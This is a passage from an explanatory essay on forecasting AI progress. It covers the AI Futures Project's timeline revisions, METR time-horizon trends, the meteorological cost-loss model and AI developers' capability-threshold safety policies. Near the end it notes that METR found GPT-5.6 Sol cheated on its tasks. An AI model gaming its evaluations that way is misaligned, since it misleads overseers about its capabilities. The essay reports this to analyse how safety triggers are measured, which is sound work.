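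| Time horizon needed | Date with a constant doubling time | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | September 2028 | July 2027 |
| 10 working years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 working years | November 2033 | August 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | December 2028 |

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal objected, among other things, that the curve's starting point hardly affects the forecast. If AI in March 2025 could manage only tasks of about one second, a thousandth of the length METR measured, the curve would reach tasks of 10 working years only five months later than it does from METR's figure. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

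In May 2025 Lifland revised both of his forecasting models in response to feedback, which made their median dates two years later. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also reported a bug in how they modelled AI's contribution to research on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, AI should have multiplied the speed of progress by 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code multiplied it by 3.06. The bug had moved one model's median by about nine months.

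Early results did not settle the argument. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success. In *tdko's shortform*, a forum user called this strong evidence against the superexponential model, because a line on one of the project's graphs reached 4 hours by the end of the year. But the central assumptions, a 4.5-month doubling time that shrinks by 10%, give only about 1.2 hours by then. By April 2026, the superexponential curve gives 2.4 hours and the constant doubling time gives 1.9. METR's estimate of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview that month is above both, but too imprecise to favor either.

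A year later, the forecasters were trying to rely less on the time-horizon curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions". The forecasters also doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. They added two other ways to estimate what fully automated coding requires, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

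### Nineteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed direction between April 2025 and November 2026. The table uses Lifland's estimates and then Kokotajlo's, because the project did not publish the same forecast each time.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, Lifland's time-horizon model | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, Lifland's overall judgement | 2030 |
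| May 2025 | Superhuman coder, Lifland's revised time-horizon model | 2029 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all of the update's authors | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, while one with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasts therefore shortened by more than the change from mid-2028 for the coder to 2027 for the researcher suggests.

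The swings were large compared with the time remaining. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date about a year and a half earlier, three months after his previous forecast. In November, he moved it at least a year earlier, less than three months after his previous forecast. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The large revisions show that the median forecasts were not accurate to within a year, even for an event only two or three years away. If ability doubles every four months, a one-year error in the date is an eightfold error in the level of ability. The revisions do not by themselves show that the earlier forecasts were bad. Lifland's 80% range in the time-horizon model of May 2025 ran from 2026 to 2052, which included 2027.

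The November revision followed a surprise over a much shorter forecasting period. In August, even the project's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Part of that error was about the state of AI when the forecast was made. METR's data suggest that faster progress began around October 2025, ten months before the August forecast, but outsiders could not see the unreleased models. The same problem affects companies' own warnings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra reports that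 in early November, Anthropic was still telling investors that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met that threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

This kind of error is a practical limit, because greater openness could reduce it. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters could have done better even with the public evidence, since about six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

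Forecasters still disagreed after reading the report. Lifland and colleagues' methods gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods relied on overlapping evidence, so their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker support than it looks. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

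### A horizon that shrinks

To see how strong feedback would affect forecasts in the model, suppose the true β is 0.5 and a forecaster believes it is 0.4. The forecaster makes a new forecast at several points before take-off, each time knowing the current level and growth rate exactly.

| Time left before take-off | Growth rate compared with the start | Forecast of the level is too low by a factor of two after | Error in the forecast take-off date |
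|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1 | 19 months | 6 months late |
| 12 months | 2 | 10 months | 3 months late |
| 6 months | 4 | 5 months | 6 weeks late |
| 3 months | 8 | 10 weeks | 3 weeks late |

The horizon is always about 80% of the time left. New measurements of the level do not lengthen it, because growth speeds up as quickly as the forecaster collects them. Measured in progress instead of time, however, the horizon is constant, with A growing about 27-fold from any starting row before the error reaches a factor of two. The costs of fast and slow technologies show a milder version of the same pattern.

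Forecasts of the take-off date become more accurate over the same period. Six months is a small error for an event two years away, and the error shrinks as the event approaches. The date can also be less sensitive to other mistakes. On Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential curve, raising the required time horizon from 10 to 1,200 working years delays the date by four months, compared with more than two and a half years on the curve with a constant doubling time. The critics reasonably objected to a result that depends so little on the data, but if the curve is right, this insensitivity makes the date easier to forecast.

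The forecaster in this example knows that the feedback is strong. If β could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5, take-off could be two to four years away, and if β could be zero or negative, there is no latest date for it. Forecasting the date therefore depends on evidence about the sign of β, and a single year of faster progress at one company is not enough to establish the sign.

People can also change the date by deliberately slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody does this substantially, and they published it with a call for the industry to pause.

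## When is a very uncertain long-range forecast still useful?

A forecast's usefulness depends on the decision it informs. A forecast about AI in 2036 may be too vague to guide an investment but good enough to justify a cheap precaution. Since the early twentieth century, meteorologists have used a simple model to work out how accurate a forecast must be for a particular decision. The model compares the cost of protection with the loss it would prevent.

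### The cost-loss model

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a person who can pay a cost C to protect against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. If the event has probability q, going without protection costs qL on average. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

q > C / L

If protection prevents only part of the damage, L stands for the part it prevents.

Suppose protection costs 2 and would avoid a loss of 50. Protection is then worthwhile if the risk is above 2/50, or 4%. Forecasters put the risk anywhere from 10% to 60%. Even at 10%, the expected loss without protection is 5, so protection is the better choice whichever forecast is right.

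If protection prevents only a tenth of the damage, the loss avoided is 5 and the threshold rises to 40%, which is inside the range. Protection is then worth buying if the risk is 60% but not if it is 10%, so the decision depends on how accurate the forecast is.

The table extends the example to other losses. The last column shows the average saving from learning whether the true risk is 10% or 60%, for a planner who thinks the two are equally likely.

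| Loss avoided | Threshold | Best choice if the risk is 10% | Best choice if the risk is 60% | Value of learning which is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | Protect | Protect | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | Do not protect | Protect | 0.5 |
| 5 | 40% | Do not protect | Protect | 0.5 |
| 3 | 67% | Do not protect | Do not protect | 0 |

When the loss avoided is 5, a planner who can't tell whether the risk is 10% or 60% uses the average of 35%, goes without protection and loses 1.75 on average. A planner who knew the risk would go without protection at 10%, losing 0.5 on average, and pay 2 for protection at 60%. The average across the two cases is 1.25, so better information is worth 0.5, and waiting a year for it makes sense only if the delay costs less than that.

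Many real decisions resemble the top row. The studies Richardson cites give thresholds of 3% for protecting drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading extra aircraft fuel and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. People who particularly dislike large losses will act at even lower probabilities.

Those users face the same choice repeatedly, so they soon notice if the probabilities are wrong. The rule also applies to a single decision, and Richardson shows that it works with any consistent measure of how much each outcome matters, not only money. But a government preparing for mass unemployment caused by AI may get only one attempt, which would give it no chance to learn from its mistakes.

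### Useful forecasts with little skill

A forecast can lose its skill on the usual score and still help some of its users. Richardson gives the example of ECMWF's spring 2002 forecasts of unusually high pressure several kilometres up. They had no skill beyond day 8 on the Brier score, but on day 10 they could still sort likely cases from unlikely ones, scoring at least 0.70 on the sorting measure described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5.

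The two scores differ because Brier skill averages the benefit over users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, while forecasts of rare events mostly help users with low thresholds. Rain of more than 20 mm in a day fell on about 2% of occasions, and ECMWF's five-day forecasts of it had a Brier skill of only 0.06. But they gave the users they suited best about 60% of the extra saving that perfect forecasts would have provided over knowing only the long-run frequency. A predictability horizon based on Brier skill can therefore be too short for someone with a low threshold.

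A highly accurate forecast is not necessarily useful either. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

Knowing how often an event happens can be enough to make a decision, as with snow in Rome in July. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, protection costs 2 and the loss without it is 50. Never protecting costs 5 on average, always protecting costs 2, and protecting only when the event is coming costs 0.2. Compared with never protecting, a user who knows only the frequency can save 3 by always protecting, out of the 4.8 that perfect foresight would save. The scale in ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* nevertheless gives this user a value of zero. Many AI risks have no known frequency, which is a bigger obstacle than low forecasting skill.

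Stating probabilities also makes a forecast useful to more people. For ordinary rain five days ahead, Richardson found that a single yes-or-no forecast helped only users whose probability threshold for acting was between about 20% and 60%. Probabilities helped a much wider group, because each user could apply their own threshold. Similarly, a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2029 is little help to someone who would act on a 5% chance of it in 2027.

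### What to use when the central estimate fails

A calibrated range lets a planner calculate the chance of a bad outcome even when the central estimate is no better than the long-run average, as with the best 25-year ranges for economic growth. The earlier forecast was for growth of 2% a year, with a 68% range of 1.4% to 2.6%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 5% chance that growth will average less than 1%. A pension fund that would fail if growth were that low should buy protection costing less than 5% of the loss it avoids. If the forecaster had mistakenly made the range half as wide, the chance would appear to be about 1 in 2,000, and the fund would turn down nearly all protection.

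When money is limited, a forecast may only need to rank risks correctly. Suppose an agency can afford to protect against only two of five risks. If its forecasters overestimate every probability by a factor of two, the same two risks still rank highest. However, the ranking cannot show whether protecting against either is worth the money, and it may be wrong if the errors differ between risks. In the 2022 tournament, for example, participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated carbon removal, so a comparison of the two could have put them in the wrong order.

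Forecasters who can't predict when an event will happen may still know what is likely to come before it. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, someone who tracked accuracy per step could anticipate the jump in success, even though the number of completed tasks would give little warning of it.

### Plans that wait for a signal

Adaptive planning uses such early signs systematically. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a version for decisions where planners cannot agree on the likely future. The planners choose a few actions to take now and prepare others for later. They then pick signposts, the measurements to monitor, and triggers, the values at which the next action begins.

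Each action has a "sell-by date", after which it no longer meets the plan's goals. The date depends on how events turn out, and planners need only a rough estimate, such as 40 to 60 years from now.

Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated the method with the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. In their scenarios for 2100, the sea rises by 35 to 85 cm and the population goes from 16 million to between 12 and 24 million. They estimated that existing policy would be adequate for about 30 years. Raising the lake's level by 10 cm would work until the 2050s with existing infrastructure. Raising it by 1.1 metres would work beyond 2100, but would require major construction that might never be needed.

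They therefore suggested starting with more efficient water use and a more flexible lake level. Planning rules would restrict building around the lake so that the government could still raise the water level later. Engineers could adapt sluices and dams when these needed maintenance anyway. Later modelling suggested that existing policy might last 50 years instead of 30. A government that had scheduled major construction by the original date could have built two decades too early, but the adaptive plan's first steps would still have made sense.

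The example illustrates the method but does not show that it produces better results than a fixed plan. Haasnoot and colleagues simplified the problem considerably and relied partly on expert judgement for the sell-by dates.

They also describe two practical difficulties. Most actions take time, so the trigger has to come well before the sell-by date. Some signals are hard to detect. River floods vary so much from year to year that a change in the climate may take a long time to show up in measurements, whereas sea level and land use change gradually and are easier to track.

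Both difficulties are worse for AI. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and the ability it guards against doubles every seven months. The trigger for starting work can be set at 30% of the dangerous level. If the ability actually doubles every four months, that trigger gives less than seven months' warning, and it should have been set at 12.5%. Adaptive planning still needs a forecast, but only for the time it takes to respond. Extrapolations of AI's task time horizon have worked over about that period, but only when they used the faster trend.

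### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI developers already use triggers of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, most of which define dangerous levels of ability that call for new safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

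A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, without having to predict when a model would do this. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Acting on a possibility fits the cost-loss rule, since a dangerous model could do far more damage than a delay.

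Some safeguards were not ready when the trigger came. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold eleven days later, while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

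OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on September 1 that Astra did meet the threshold. The company released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The trigger changed what the company did without anyone forecasting the date, but a forecast a few months ahead could have given engineers time to prepare. The thresholds can also become outdated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as models approached or reached its critical levels.

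An earlier trigger can provide more time. Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations" frequent enough to provide notice before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to an updated post (Google DeepMind, 2025).

A company can also act on a forecast that a model will cross the threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met this threshold relied on expected progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document dated the day before said Anthropic's newest model probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Including expectations gives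 the company more time to prepare, but the trigger then depends on the quality of the forecast.

Whoever sets a trigger must be able to measure it and be willing to act on it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. Measurements can also be ambiguous, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks. As for willingness, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone because, if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

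### When numbers lend false authority

The cost-loss rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. Weather forecasters can check this against thousands of past forecasts and correct any bias. Nobody can do this for a risk with no comparable cases, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. An untested estimate can make a decision look like the result of a calculation when someone had already made it for other reasons.

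This objection is strong when nobody has tested the range. In the first example, protection seemed worthwhile because every forecast was above 4%. But if the forecasters have no relevant track record, the true risk could be 1%. Protection would then cost 2 and avoid an expected loss of 0.5. Agreement among the forecasters provides little reassurance if they all rely on the same arguments.

When the possible loss is extremely large, even a tiny probability can justify protection. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost of protecting against it, protection is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 0.01%, and no track record could show whether the risk of a unique event is above or below that. The decision then depends on the assumed size of the loss, and quoting a probability of 5% or 20% only makes the decision look more precise. A useful check is to ask supporters and opponents of a policy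 what probability would change their minds. If no plausible probability would, they are not relying on the forecast.

The objection is also strong when protection is expensive. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A precaution that costs 0.1% of the loss it would avoid passes the test at every estimate in that range. One that costs 3% passes at only some of them, so its supporters need to show why the higher estimates deserve more trust.

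People may also disagree about who should bear the costs, which a more accurate forecast would not settle. Suppose a safety rule would spare each person affected a loss of 50, but would cost most of them 2 and the members of one group 20 each. The rule is worthwhile for most people if the chance of the loss is above 4%, but for that group only if it is above 40%. They could all accept a forecast of 20% and still disagree about whether to adopt the rule.

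The objection is much weaker when protection costs little or is worth having anyway, like the improvements to Dutch water use. Supporters of such a measure can make their case without a precise probability. In the first example, they only need to show that the risk is above 4%.
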